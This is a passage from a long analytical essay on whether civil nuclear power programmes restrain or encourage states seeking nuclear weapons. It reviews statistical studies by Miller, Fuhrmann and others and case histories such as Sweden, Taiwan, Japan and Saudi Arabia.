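Miller tested the claim about discovery using declassified American intelligence assessments. Two other political scientists, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, had already coded each assessment by whether the analysts judged a weapons programme's progress correctly, underestimated it or overestimated it. Miller kept the assessments of countries that, on a standard list, were pursuing nuclear weapons. That left 60 assessments of 15 countries, which he divided by whether the country had a power reactor operating or under construction.

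| American assessment of weapons progress | Energy programme | No energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Overestimated | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Neither | 37% | 33% |

The bottom row is what remains after subtracting the other two. The percentages are consistent with 27 assessments of countries with an energy programme and 33 of countries without one, which gives 4 and 17 underestimates respectively. This difference is statistically significant, even after controlling for the year and whether the country was an American ally or adversary.

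But the analysts were not noticeably more accurate about countries with reactors. They were wrong nearly two thirds of the time in both groups, mostly overestimating the progress of countries with reactors and underestimating that of countries without them. Better information should have made both kinds of error rarer. The pattern looks more like a tendency to assume that a country with reactors is further along than it is. The Central Intelligence Agency made the reverse mistake about Iraq in 1983. It found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" there, and thought Iraq's chances of getting a bomb by the 1990s depended on a foreign supplier selling it a large reactor soon, but Iraq chose another route.

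Even exaggerated suspicion can hold a state back, because governments act on what their analysts tell them and may put pressure on a state that has done much less than they think. When Miller counted only reactors already in operation, overestimates and underestimates both became less common, which fits better with the idea that reactors make a country easier to observe. But the drop in underestimates was no longer statistically significant on that narrower measure.

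The sample has weaknesses too. Governments choose what to declassify, and they may withhold assessments that missed a weapons programme. The sample also leaves out Australia, Egypt and Syria, which all pursued weapons without an energy programme. In a 1966 estimate, American analysts concluded that neither Australia nor Egypt was seeking the bomb, though the list of weapons seekers that Miller uses includes both. Adding such cases would probably widen the gap in his favour. But the 60 assessments cover only 15 countries and are not independent, because an agency that misreads a country one year is likely to misread it the next, so a few countries could account for much of the difference.

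### When sanctions followed

For the second test, Miller looked at every year from 1945 to 2000 in which a state was pursuing nuclear weapons, and checked whether the United States had sanctions on that state for doing so. Sanctions were in place in 29% of the country-years with a nuclear energy programme and 8.9% of those without. The gap remained after he allowed for the state's relations with the United States and for the period after 1976, when American law required sanctions in some cases.

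Some of this gap may arise because countries with reactors have more nuclear trade to cut off than countries without them. The figures also cannot show that sanctions work, because they leave out governments that stopped when threatened and so were never sanctioned. In most of the cases they do include, the threat had failed. Miller himself writes that unilateral American sanctions have not been very effective at ending weapons programmes, although they may delay them until a new leader or a safer region removes the reason for wanting the bomb. Evidence that the threat works has to come from countries that gave up their weapons efforts.

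### Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea

Sweden designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly as a route to the bomb. Its reactors would generate electricity and produce plutonium as a by-product. By the early 1960s this plan had become hard to carry out. The reactors used American heavy water, and making weapons with it would have gone against the spirit of Sweden's agreement with the United States. Sweden also lacked a reprocessing plant, and its energy programme was too small to justify one commercially before about 1975.

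By 1963 officials in Sweden's energy programme had concluded that light water reactors running on enriched uranium would make more financial sense. The United States was keeping enriched uranium cheap to encourage countries to choose such reactors. They would produce plutonium less suited to weapons, and their fuel would come with American inspections. Miller cites the historian Thomas Jonter, who argues that Sweden became dependent on American technology because it had tied its weapons plans to its power programme. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but cheap fuel had made pursuing it through the civil programme much less attractive.

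Taiwan and South Korea both started weapons programmes shortly before they began building power reactors in the 1970s. Taiwan imported over 80% of its energy, mostly as oil, and wanted nuclear power to reduce that dependence. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear work, most said Taiwan had to accept because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar American threat, and Canada refused to let it have power reactors unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

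The Taiwanese meeting is the best evidence that the need for reactor fuel can hold a state back, because the officials themselves gave fuel as their reason. But the United States was also threatening to withdraw aid and military protection from both Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan faced a threat from China and South Korea faced one from North Korea, so losing that protection would have been at least as frightening as losing reactor fuel.

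Taiwan also went back to secret weapons work in the 1980s, when it had six power reactors, even though it depended on American fuel. A senior scientist at an official nuclear institute, who had been informing the CIA, helped to end the work. It stopped in 1988, after the scientist left for the United States and Washington made Taiwan close the research reactor involved. South Korean scientists kept smaller experiments secret until 2004, when their government admitted that they had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000 without telling the inspectors.

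### Japan and the people who can say no

Japan has enrichment and reprocessing plants, a large stock of plutonium and nuclear-armed neighbours, but it has never actively pursued a bomb. Miller lists several reasons, including American protection, public opposition and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says their effects are hard to separate. He also includes the nuclear industry among the reasons, drawing on work by Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California.

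Hymans, in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011), argues that a country is less likely to build a bomb if many different groups, which he calls veto players, have to agree first. In 1950s Japan, the politician Yasuhiro Nakasone wanted a nuclear programme run from the top so that a future prime minister could quickly turn it to weapons, but he failed to get one. Private electricity companies feared that a state programme would threaten their independence, so they sought and won a large role. The Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to promote peaceful uses and took it more seriously than Nakasone had expected. One of its first members, Hiromi Arisawa, said on retiring in 1972 that people had repeatedly pressed him to allow basic research on a bomb and that he had always refused.

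The electricity companies also influenced the choice of reactor. Japan's first power reactor was a British design that interested Nakasone because it could make weapons-grade plutonium. It ran into technical trouble, and the companies demanded American light water reactors instead. In 1968 they won the right to own the plutonium in their used fuel. The trade ministry became a fourth veto player in the 1970s, and the governors of Japan's prefectures became a fifth in the 1990s, when they began to block new nuclear plants. Nakasone became prime minister in 1982 and served for five years without significantly changing nuclear policy.

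Several of these groups would lose money if Japan built a bomb. The trade ministry cares about exports. By 2011 the manufacturers were selling reactors abroad, and that market depended on the non-proliferation rules that a Japanese bomb would break. When North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even considering a Japanese one, because it might disrupt their reprocessing plans.

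India's nuclear scientists lobbied for a bomb, while Japan's nuclear companies had good reasons to oppose one. Hymans attributes much of this difference to how the two countries organised their nuclear work. India's nuclear commission answered directly to the prime minister, worked in secret and could exclude parliament. A civil programme organised this way does little to hold a country back from the bomb, however many reactors it builds.

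Hymans also stresses that private companies owned most of Japan's roughly 35 tonnes of plutonium, and that at least 24 tonnes were in Europe for reprocessing. But the remaining 11 tonnes would be enough for more than 1,300 bombs at 8 kg each, and a government that had decided to break a treaty could also take a company's property. The commercial motive has weakened since he wrote. Westinghouse, the American reactor builder that Toshiba bought in 2006, filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and Vietnam cancelled the nuclear programme that Japanese firms had hoped to supply.

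### Foreign help that slows a programme

In his chapter *Stop Helping Me*, Montgomery argued that foreign help may even slow down a weapons programme. Much of the skill needed to run centrifuges or a reprocessing plant comes only from practice, and a state that imports the equipment may never acquire that skill. Iran, North Korea and Libya all received centrifuge technology through Khan's network, but none reached a bomb much faster as a result. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he similarly takes the view that 3-D printing and artificial intelligence do not independently help or hinder proliferation.

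In *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, Hymans offers a different reason. He starts from the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave or complain, and argues that training abroad makes both easier for scientists. They can more easily find jobs there, and those who come home are in a stronger position to argue with politicians. He applies this to Yugoslavia, which received generous civil help and considered a bomb but never got one.

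One country is weak evidence for a general rule. The United States trained Indian scientists in reprocessing at Oak Ridge, and they went home and separated plutonium. Civil help probably slows a weapons programme when the equipment arrives without the skills or the scientists leave, and speeds it up when the skills come with the equipment and the scientists stay.

### The secret route

A state can avoid both restraints by having no energy programme. Israel secretly began building a reactor and a reprocessing plant in the late 1950s with French help. American intelligence learned of the weapons programme only a few years later, and kept underestimating its progress through the 1960s.

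North Korea started building a plutonium-producing reactor in 1980. The United States spotted it in 1982 and realised in 1984 that it was larger and better suited to making plutonium than first thought, but was not convinced until 1989 that North Korea wanted a bomb. According to the IAEA's analysis, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two weapons by the time international pressure began in 1992.

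Iraq turned to enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak research reactor in 1981. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War and later inspections ended the programme. The war was mainly over Kuwait rather than the programme, most of which Iraq had managed to keep hidden.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, argues that many countries could take this route, because a state with fairly modest technical skills could build its own gas centrifuges without a reactor or an energy programme, and most countries that developed centrifuges themselves did so undetected. A centrifuge plant gives off very little that outsiders can detect. By the formula given earlier, making 25 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 separative work units. If one simple centrifuge does about one unit a year, a thousand would need almost five years and three thousand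 less than two. The plant would also need about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium, which a country without mines would have to buy or smuggle.

Kemp's argument weakens both the case for Miller's restraints and the case against reactors. If a state can make bomb uranium in an ordinary-looking building, monitoring its power stations will not reveal the work, and refusing to sell it power stations will not prevent it. Miller also concludes that refusing sales will not stop a state, and warns that blocking an energy programme may push it towards a secret effort over which the United States has less influence.

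A state can run a secret nuclear programme alongside its civil one. Iran was openly building a power reactor at Bushehr with Russian help while it secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exile group exposed in 2002. Foreign agencies can still follow such a state's known scientists and suppliers, which puts it at some disadvantage compared with Israel or North Korea. But the power station may also draw attention away from the secret work.

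### Friends, and everyone else

Miller notes that Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were all American allies or friends, and calls them easy cases for his argument, useful for checking that it is plausible. The United States could offer such countries protection and threaten to withdraw it, which it could not do to an enemy. Australia, another American ally, gave up its pursuit of weapons although it had no power reactors to lose, so friendship with the United States may be enough to hold a state back even without a threat to its fuel supply.

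In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, credits alliances, export controls, and the threat of sanctions or force with holding states back from the bomb. He thinks a shared norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of them. Only export controls work mainly through civil nuclear trade, and all of these factors could restrain a country that has no power reactors.

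The countries that built bombs despite having energy programmes show where the fuel restraint fails. Miller finds that the United States mostly judged the French, Indian and Pakistani programmes correctly or overestimated them, so detection did not stop them. It neither threatened France with sanctions nor imposed any. It penalised India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but later waived the sanctions because of other priorities in the region. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's power station at Tarapur, France took over in 1982. South Africa's leaders faced sanctions, but believed these would continue because of apartheid whatever they did about the bomb, so the sanctions gave them no reason to stop.

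### Who sells the reactors now

The argument therefore depends on suppliers being willing to refuse a sale. In the 2017 Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Miller warned that the United States was losing its place in the market and, with it, some of its influence. Russia had become the dominant exporter. It had a strong record on non-proliferation but was scaling back some of its work in that area as relations with Washington worsened. China had once given Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs, though it had since joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and become more careful.

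Russia has kept its position in the market since then. In 2025 it was building power reactors in Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh, among other countries, and China was building another in nuclear-armed Pakistan. In September 2025, just before United Nations sanctions on Iran came back into force, Iran and the Russian state company Rosatom agreed a deal worth about $25 billion for four new reactors. By then Iran had been at odds with inspectors for years. Even if the reactors are never built, the deal suggests that Russia will not use civil trade to punish Iran. This corresponds to the third row of the invented figures above, where the suppliers keep selling.

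Russian exports still restrain buyers in one way. Russia usually supplies the fuel and takes it back after use, so the buyer doesn't need an enrichment plant and does not build up plutonium. But the buyer depends on Moscow for fuel, and Moscow would decide whether to cut off the supply if the buyer started a weapons programme.

Scholars and commentators disagree about whether the United States should promote nuclear exports. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the Journal of Global Security Studies, argues that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance has overshadowed its role in preventing proliferation. Miller's brief urges the United States to revive its exports. It also advises against insisting on the "gold standard", a formal promise never to enrich or reprocess, because buyers can go to Russia instead. *We need a better plan for nuclear non-proliferation*, an opinion piece in the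 Washington Examiner, recommends that the United States strengthen its alliances and stop pushing reactor exports. It warns that allies who doubt American protection may want their own bombs, and that reactors would help them get there.

Saudi Arabia is a test of these positions. Its crown prince said in 2018 that the country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did, and its energy minister has said that it means to enrich uranium. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments declared negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation complete. Before American firms can build a reactor there, the two governments also need a formal agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, because lesser memoranda are not legally enough (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). The United Arab Emirates accepted the gold standard in its 2009 agreement. If the Saudis keep the right to enrich, American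 reactors would give Washington some influence over them, but an enrichment plant would in time reduce that influence by letting them make their own fuel.

Dropping the gold standard wins reactor sales and some leverage, but it gives up the buyer's pledge not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which is the part of the bargain that matters most for preventing a bomb. A buyer with a light water reactor, imported fuel and no reprocessing plant is vulnerable to pressure from its supplier. An enrichment plant removes much of that vulnerability. Miller's advice works only if Washington can block enrichment later by quieter means, as he thinks it can. That will be difficult if the buyer already has a written right to enrich.

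South Korea has been asking for similar freedom. Its agreement with the United States requires American consent before it enriches uranium or reprocesses American-supplied fuel. In November 2025 the two governments said in a joint statement that the United States supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. Polls regularly find that around 70% of South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

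South Korea's alliance with the United States does not exempt it from non-proliferation rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that almost all of America's non-nuclear friends are full members of the non-proliferation regime, and it considers what Washington could do if an ally triggered American sanctions. Washington might well hesitate to punish a country that it has promised to defend. In The Washington Quarterly, Toby Dalton (2026) recalls an old warning against assuming that governments can control proliferation "as selectively as we might like", and he traces decades of American policy to the logic of that warning. An exception for either South Korea or Saudi Arabia would make it harder to refuse the other.

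If South Korea had its own enrichment plant, it would no longer need foreign enriched fuel, and the threat that helped to stop its weapons programme in the 1970s would be much weaker. It would still have to import natural uranium. South Korea has also built reactors in the United Arab Emirates and has a contract to build more in the Czech Republic, so building a bomb would now put its nuclear industry's foreign business at risk.

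## Are states with civil nuclear programmes more likely to seek or build weapons?

Civil nuclear programmes helped India, France and South Africa build nuclear weapons, while Taiwan's need for imported reactor fuel helped to stop its weapons programme. These cases can't establish which effect is more typical, because historians write mostly about countries that pursued weapons. Statistical studies also include countries that never did, and several link civil nuclear assistance to a higher chance that a country will seek or build weapons. However, the most direct test of power reactors found no clear effect.

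All of these studies depend on a list of which countries sought nuclear weapons, and when. Researchers mostly use one by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way or another by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke. In the versions available in 2008, Singh and Way dated the start of Iraq's programme to 1982, while Jo and Gartzke dated it to 1973. Only Jo and Gartzke included Sweden and Yugoslavia. Neither list has many more than twenty countries, so a few differences like these can change a study's result.

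### Cooperation agreements

Before one country supplies another with civil nuclear technology, materials or training, the two governments almost always sign an agreement. In his 2008 dissertation, Fuhrmann used a list of more than 2,000 such agreements to count how many each country had signed as a recipient since 1950. The count never falls, because a country keeps the knowledge it has received.

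He then tested whether countries with more agreements started weapons programmes sooner. His method, called Cox regression, estimates a hazard, which here means the rate at which countries without a weapons programme start one:

hazard = baseline × exp(b × agreements + effects of other factors)

The other factors include wealth, industry, rivalries, recent military disputes, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and trade. With Singh and Way's dates, b was 0.106. Since e^0.106 is about 1.11, each extra agreement was associated with an 11% higher hazard. But the hazard is low to begin with. If a country has a 0.24% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, an 11% increase would bring it to about 0.27%.

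The effect of agreements accumulates, though. Argentina had received 15 by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when, according to Singh and Way, its weapons programme began. Fuhrmann puts its hazard in 1978 at 88% above the 1968 level, adding 11% for each of the eight additional agreements. But increases in a hazard model multiply, so the figure should be about 130%. Having a long-term rival made the hazard nearly ten times as high, a far larger effect than that of any single agreement. Having a steel industry and more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity made it about four times as high.

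The 11% depends heavily on the other factors in the model. When Fuhrmann left them all out, each agreement raised the hazard by only 1.7%. The likely reason is that several of the biggest recipients were rich countries that never sought a bomb, including Japan with 122 agreements by 2000, Italy with 112 and Belgium with 93. In the fuller model, their restraint counts as an effect of wealth and other traits, so the estimated effect of agreements can be larger. The 11% also cannot hold for any number of agreements. If it did, Japan's 122 agreements would have made it more than 300,000 times as likely to start a weapons programme as an otherwise identical Japan with none.

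The estimate is also not very precise. With Singh and Way's dates, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level in most versions of the model, though it is significant at the usual 5% level with Jo and Gartzke's. The estimated effect of belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is even less stable. Membership appears to cut the hazard by about 90% with Singh and Way's dates but has no reliable effect with Jo and Gartzke's.

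*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), the published version of this research, adds that the link is strongest for countries that also face a security threat, which fits Holdren's idea of temptation. It also repeats Fuhrmann's claim that even seemingly harmless help raises the risk, and concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. The claim about harmless help rests on a count of all agreements together. Because that count includes both training courses and fuel plants, it is poor evidence that training courses alone are dangerous.

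Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor criticised Fuhrmann's argument the next year in letters published with his reply in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig had already published a rival account of which kinds of nuclear assistance lead to weapons.

### Sensitive help, technical aid and know-how

Kroenig studied "sensitive nuclear assistance", which he defined as help with designing or building a nuclear weapon, large transfers of weapon-grade material, or help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Countries that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

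Fuhrmann added Kroenig's measure of sensitive help to his own models, alongside the count of agreements. Sensitive help made acquisition between five and eight times as likely, depending on which dates he used. These estimates are very uncertain. With Singh and Way's dates, the 95% interval runs from slightly more than one to almost fifty times. Sensitive help had no consistent effect on whether a country started a weapons programme. Both results make sense if governments decide to seek a bomb for political reasons and then need fissile material to build it.

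Kroenig's result is limited evidence about peaceful use because his measure includes giving another state a bomb design or uranium ready for use in a bomb. It also includes help with enrichment and reprocessing, which is more relevant here, but a government can ask for that help with a bomb already in mind. His result is still a good reason to doubt that all civil assistance is equally dangerous. In Fuhrmann's models, the number of agreements still had an effect after he allowed for sensitive help, so the two men disagree about whether ordinary assistance adds a risk of its own.

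Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Miller, they found that countries receiving the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. But a country planning a weapon has more reason than most to ask for such help, so the link could exist even if the aid had no effect.

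Jo and Gartzke (2007) measured each country's technical capability, regardless of who had helped it. They gave each country one point for each of seven things: uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists and engineers, specialists in electronics or explosives, nitric acid production, and electricity production. Countries with higher scores were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. However, most of the points have little to do with civil nuclear work. A country with mines, a chemical industry and a munitions factory could score five or six without building a reactor.

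Miller remarks that a link between weapons and nuclear knowledge in general is close to a tautology, because nobody can build a bomb without such knowledge. He is right about acquiring weapons, but these studies also make the more interesting and less obvious claim that knowledge makes a government more likely to start trying.

### Power reactors

None of this research was mainly about power reactors. In 2011, Sagan still listed whether the civil nuclear industry restrains states or makes proliferation easier as an important open question. Several researchers had touched on it, including Kroenig, Brown and Kaplow, and Fuhrmann in an article on why countries build power plants. Miller notes that such work often found a surprisingly weak association between nuclear power and proliferation, although much of it compared countries with and without reactors without controlling for other factors.

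Miller counted 28 countries that had an energy programme between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Four of these (Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia) seriously considered pursuing them, and only Romania had begun its energy programme before doing so. Since 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, 17 countries have pursued weapons. Ten of them had an energy programme at some point while pursuing weapons, but only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began the energy programme first.

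Even these five are doubtful examples of reactors leading to weapons programmes. During its war with Iraq, Iran stopped work on its reactor at Bushehr and then began its weapons programme. Pakistan's weapons programme began eleven months before its first power reactor started up. Only Argentina had a working power reactor beforehand, and scholars dispute whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

These timing comparisons make it hard to argue that working reactors are a common cause of weapons programmes, but they don't show whether countries with reactors start such programmes more often than other countries do. To test that, Miller used country-years from 1954 to 2000, each representing one country in one year. He left out countries while a weapons programme was under way and checked whether each remaining country started one the following year. In the table below, the number of starts is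 derived from his percentages, and the intervals come from a standard exact calculation.

| Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 14 in 5,606 | 0.25% | 0.14% to 0.42% |
| Power reactor operating | 1 in 592 | 0.17% | 0.004% to 0.94% |
| None operating or under construction | 11 in 5,418 | 0.20% | 0.10% to 0.36% |
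| Operating or under construction | 4 in 780 | 0.51% | 0.14% to 1.31% |

Countries with working reactors have a slightly lower chance of a weapons programme than countries without them. If the group also includes countries still building reactors, its members' chance is two and a half times that of other countries. The p-value for this larger gap is 0.10, meaning that if reactors made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten.

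The two comparisons differ because of very few cases. In 188 country-years, a country was building a reactor but had none running. Three weapons programmes began in those years, or 1.6% a year, about eight times the rate for countries with no energy programme. One of the three was in Iran, where the construction site was idle. One explanation for the high rate is that some governments wanted both reactors and weapons and started on both at about the same time. Another is that a country without a working reactor doesn't yet need foreign fuel, so suppliers have less power over it. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. With only fifteen cases to search, a striking pattern would probably turn up by chance.

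### The nine models

Countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrial than others, and this could affect their interest in weapons. Miller therefore used logistic regression, which estimates the odds of an event while holding other factors fixed. If p is the chance that a country starts a weapons programme in a given year,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (energy programme) + effects of other factors

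and e^b is the number by which an energy programme multiplies the odds. He measured energy programmes in three ways: a reactor operating or under construction, a reactor operating, and the number of reactors operating. For each measure he ran a model that allowed only for the passage of time, one that added wealth and industry, and one that added politics, including rivalries, alliances and trade. This made nine models. In seven of them b was negative, which would mean that energy programmes reduce the chance of a weapons programme. In none could he distinguish b from zero at the 95% level.

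Miller came closest to a positive result when he used the broadest measure and did not control for wealth or industry. In that model, an energy programme multiplied the odds by 2.7 (p = 0.09). The multiplier fell to 2.1 (p = 0.26) when he removed Iran, and to 1.4 when he kept Iran but controlled for wealth and industry. In the model with those controls, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.2.

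Removing Iran changes the result of the significance test more than it changes the range of plausible effects. With Iran included, the p-value of 0.09 implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.9 to 9, and without Iran the interval is about 0.6 to 8. Both intervals are consistent with no effect and with reactors making a weapons programme several times more likely.

Miller also tried the other factors one at a time, in another 24 models. Energy programmes had a significant positive effect in only one, and that effect disappeared when he allowed for industry. His results also held when he used Jo and Gartzke's list of weapons programmes or a third list by Philipp Bleek, and when he looked only at the years after 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. These checks make it unlikely that he got his answer by picking a convenient model, but they can't make up for the shortage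 of cases, because they all reuse nearly the same fifteen or so decisions.

### What one case can tell us

The figure of 0.17% for countries with working reactors represents a single start, Argentina's, in 592 country-years. To find the upper end of the exact interval, suppose that the true yearly chance is p and ask how high it could be before one start or none became very unlikely:

(1 − p)^592 + 592 × p × (1 − p)^591 = 0.025

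This gives p = 0.94%. For the lower end, ask how small p could be before even one start became very unlikely:

1 − (1 − p)^592 = 0.025

This gives a yearly chance of about 0.004%, which amounts to less than 0.1% over twenty years. A yearly chance of 0.94% amounts to about 17% over the same period, compared with about 5% for a country with no working reactor. The data are therefore consistent both with working reactors almost eliminating the risk of a weapons programme and with them more than tripling it.

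If a working reactor doubled the yearly chance of a start from 0.25% to 0.5%, we should expect about three starts in 592 country-years, but we would still see one or none about a fifth of the time. If a reactor instead halved the chance, we should expect 0.7 starts, and would see at least one about half the time. The single start observed, Argentina's, is therefore consistent with either effect. If Hymans is right that Argentina never wanted a bomb, the count falls to zero, but the upper end of the interval is still 0.62%, well above the rate for countries without reactors.

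The exact calculation also treats country-years as independent. Belgium's choices in 1985 and 1986, for example, are nearly the same choice, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than calculated.

Miller admits that his tests have limited statistical power, but says this would worry him more if he had found large positive effects with large margins of error. Most of his estimates are small and negative. The data count against the view that a working reactor makes a weapons programme ten times as likely, but they do not rule out a doubling of the risk. Miller concludes that the technical help and the political restraints produce "a near-zero effect in the aggregate". This is a stronger claim than his results support, because an estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero does not prove that the effect is zero.

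Waiting for more data will not help much, because collecting enough would take more than another century. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the yearly rate at which countries start seeking weapons, from 0.25% to 0.5%, a researcher would need about 4,000 country-years with working reactors, even if the rate for other countries were known exactly. Only about thirty countries have such reactors, and some of them already have nuclear weapons and so can't start seeking them.

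### From trying to succeeding

A civil programme could also matter after a country has decided to seek a bomb. Miller checked whether each of the 17 countries that have pursued weapons since 1954 had an energy programme in the year it either succeeded or gave up. He used 2017 for Iran and Syria, whose efforts may not have ended.

| Situation at the end of the effort | Acquired weapons | Did not |
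|---|---|---|
| Energy programme | France, India, Pakistan, South Africa | Argentina, Brazil, Iran, South Korea, Taiwan |
| No energy programme | China, Israel, North Korea | Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Syria |

Four of the nine states with an energy programme succeeded (44%), as did three of the eight without one (37.5%). These shares are nearly equal, but their exact 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 14% to 79% and 9% to 76%. The data are therefore consistent with a civil programme doubling the chance of success, as in the invented example at the start, or halving it.

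North Korea is hard to classify. An American-led consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002, under a 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production, but stopped the following year. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Miller counts it as having no energy programme because it kept its own reactors secret for years and satellite pictures from the early 2000s show no power lines connected to them.

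If he had put North Korea in the other group, five of ten countries with energy programmes would have succeeded, compared with two of seven without. That gap, 50% against 29%, would favour the critics of nuclear power but is far from statistically significant. With Bleek's list, the success rate is 50% with an energy programme and 60% without, and moving North Korea changes these rates to 55% and 50%. With Jo and Gartzke's list, countries without energy programmes have the higher success rate whichever group North Korea is in. Because moving one country can reverse the result, the comparison is weak evidence.

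Whichever list is used, the results could also reflect how determined governments are. If reactors deter hesitant governments from trying to build a bomb, those that try anyway will be unusually determined, and determined governments probably succeed more often. Energy programmes would then appear to help a country build a bomb even if their equipment and engineers contributed nothing. The table also groups countries that gave up under pressure with those that failed for lack of skill, although Miller's theory is about pressure and Holdren's is about skill.

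Fuhrmann's figures for acquisition combine the chance of trying to build a bomb with the chance of succeeding, because he followed every country from 1950 until it got a bomb, whether or not it had ever tried to. Each extra agreement raised the hazard of acquiring a bomb by 12% and the hazard of trying by 11%. If we divide 1.12 by 1.11, each agreement makes a country that is already trying only about 1% more likely to succeed. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, the increases are 8% for acquiring and 12% for trying, and the same division gives a small fall in the chance of success.

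This division is rough because the two hazards come from separate models with wide margins of error, but it suggests that agreements mostly predict which countries will try to build a bomb. That result is odd if civil help matters because it supplies the means to build one, and more natural if the help tempts governments to try or if governments that already want a bomb seek out the help.

### Agreements are not reactors

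Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they measure different things. In his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann separated agreements by type and found that those concerning nuclear energy were also associated with a higher chance of pursuing weapons. Miller replies that many countries signed such agreements but never built a power reactor, and he names 24, including Denmark, Chile and New Zealand.

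Miller's list also includes Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the seven countries that by his count pursued weapons with no energy programme. The same country can therefore count as evidence for both Fuhrmann and Miller. Iraq, for example, made civil nuclear deals with France, Italy and Brazil before 1982, when Singh and Way say its weapons programme began. In Fuhrmann's data it is a country that received civil help and then sought a bomb, and in Miller's it is a country that sought a bomb without power reactors. But such cases explain only a little of the disagreement, because Australia, Egypt and Syria are missing from both lists of weapons programmes in Fuhrmann's dissertation, and Libya's cooperation with the Soviet Union began in 1975, five years after Singh and Way's date for its weapons programme.

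Miller thinks his two restraints also help explain the difference, because they are much stronger for a country with power reactors than for one with only a research reactor and a training agreement. If he is right, small civil nuclear programmes may be riskier than large ones, because countries learn many of the same skills from them but foreign governments have much less to threaten.

### Which came first

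A government that wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil nuclear agreements, because they give it training and cover. If governments sign for that reason, the agreements would predict weapons programmes without causing them. Consistent with this, Fuhrmann himself found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology, and that countries which had legally renounced the weapons were less likely to receive it.

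Suppliers' motives also make it hard to tell whether civil nuclear help leads countries to seek weapons. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that concern about proliferation did little to explain who received help. Fuhrmann's dissertation shows that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies. A country chosen because it has a powerful enemy has an obvious reason to want a bomb, with or without help. Fuhrmann controlled for rivalries and recent disputes, but these are crude measures of how threatened a government feels.

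To deal with reverse causation, Fuhrmann estimated two equations together, one predicting how many agreements a country has and the other predicting whether it is pursuing weapons. The method replaces the actual number of agreements with the number predicted from other factors. This predicted number was still associated with weapons programmes, using either set of dates.

The check works only if some of those other factors affect the wish for a bomb solely through their effect on agreements. The price of oil plausibly qualifies because expensive oil makes nuclear power attractive and has little to do with bombs. But he also used rivalry with a superpower, which could easily make a government want a bomb. The results were also unstable. The estimated effect was three times as large with Singh and Way's dates as with Jo and Gartzke's, and industrial capacity, one of the strongest predictors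 in his main models, no longer mattered. The check provides some evidence against pure reverse causation, but not enough to rule it out.

Miller addresses reverse causation by checking whether a country had reactors in the year before its weapons programme began. This excludes countries that started building reactors after they started seeking a bomb, but not governments that thought about weapons for years and chose their reactors with weapons in mind, as some French officials did. Such cases would make reactors look more dangerous than they are, so they cannot explain why Miller found so little link between reactors and weapons programmes.

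### Hiding an effect by allowing for it

Researchers control for wealth because wealth can lead to both reactors and bombs. If they also control for a result of having reactors, they remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. In this invented example, reactors raise the chance of a weapons programme only by training engineers.

| Invented case | Countries with enough engineers | Chance of seeking a bomb with engineers | Chance without engineers | Overall chance |
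|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reactors | 80% | 5% | 1% | 4.2% |
| Without reactors | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.8% |

Reactors more than double the overall chance. But the chance is 5% among countries that have engineers and 1% among countries that don't, with or without reactors. A researcher who compares countries only within one of these groups will miss the effect, because reactors raise the chance by making countries more likely to have engineers.

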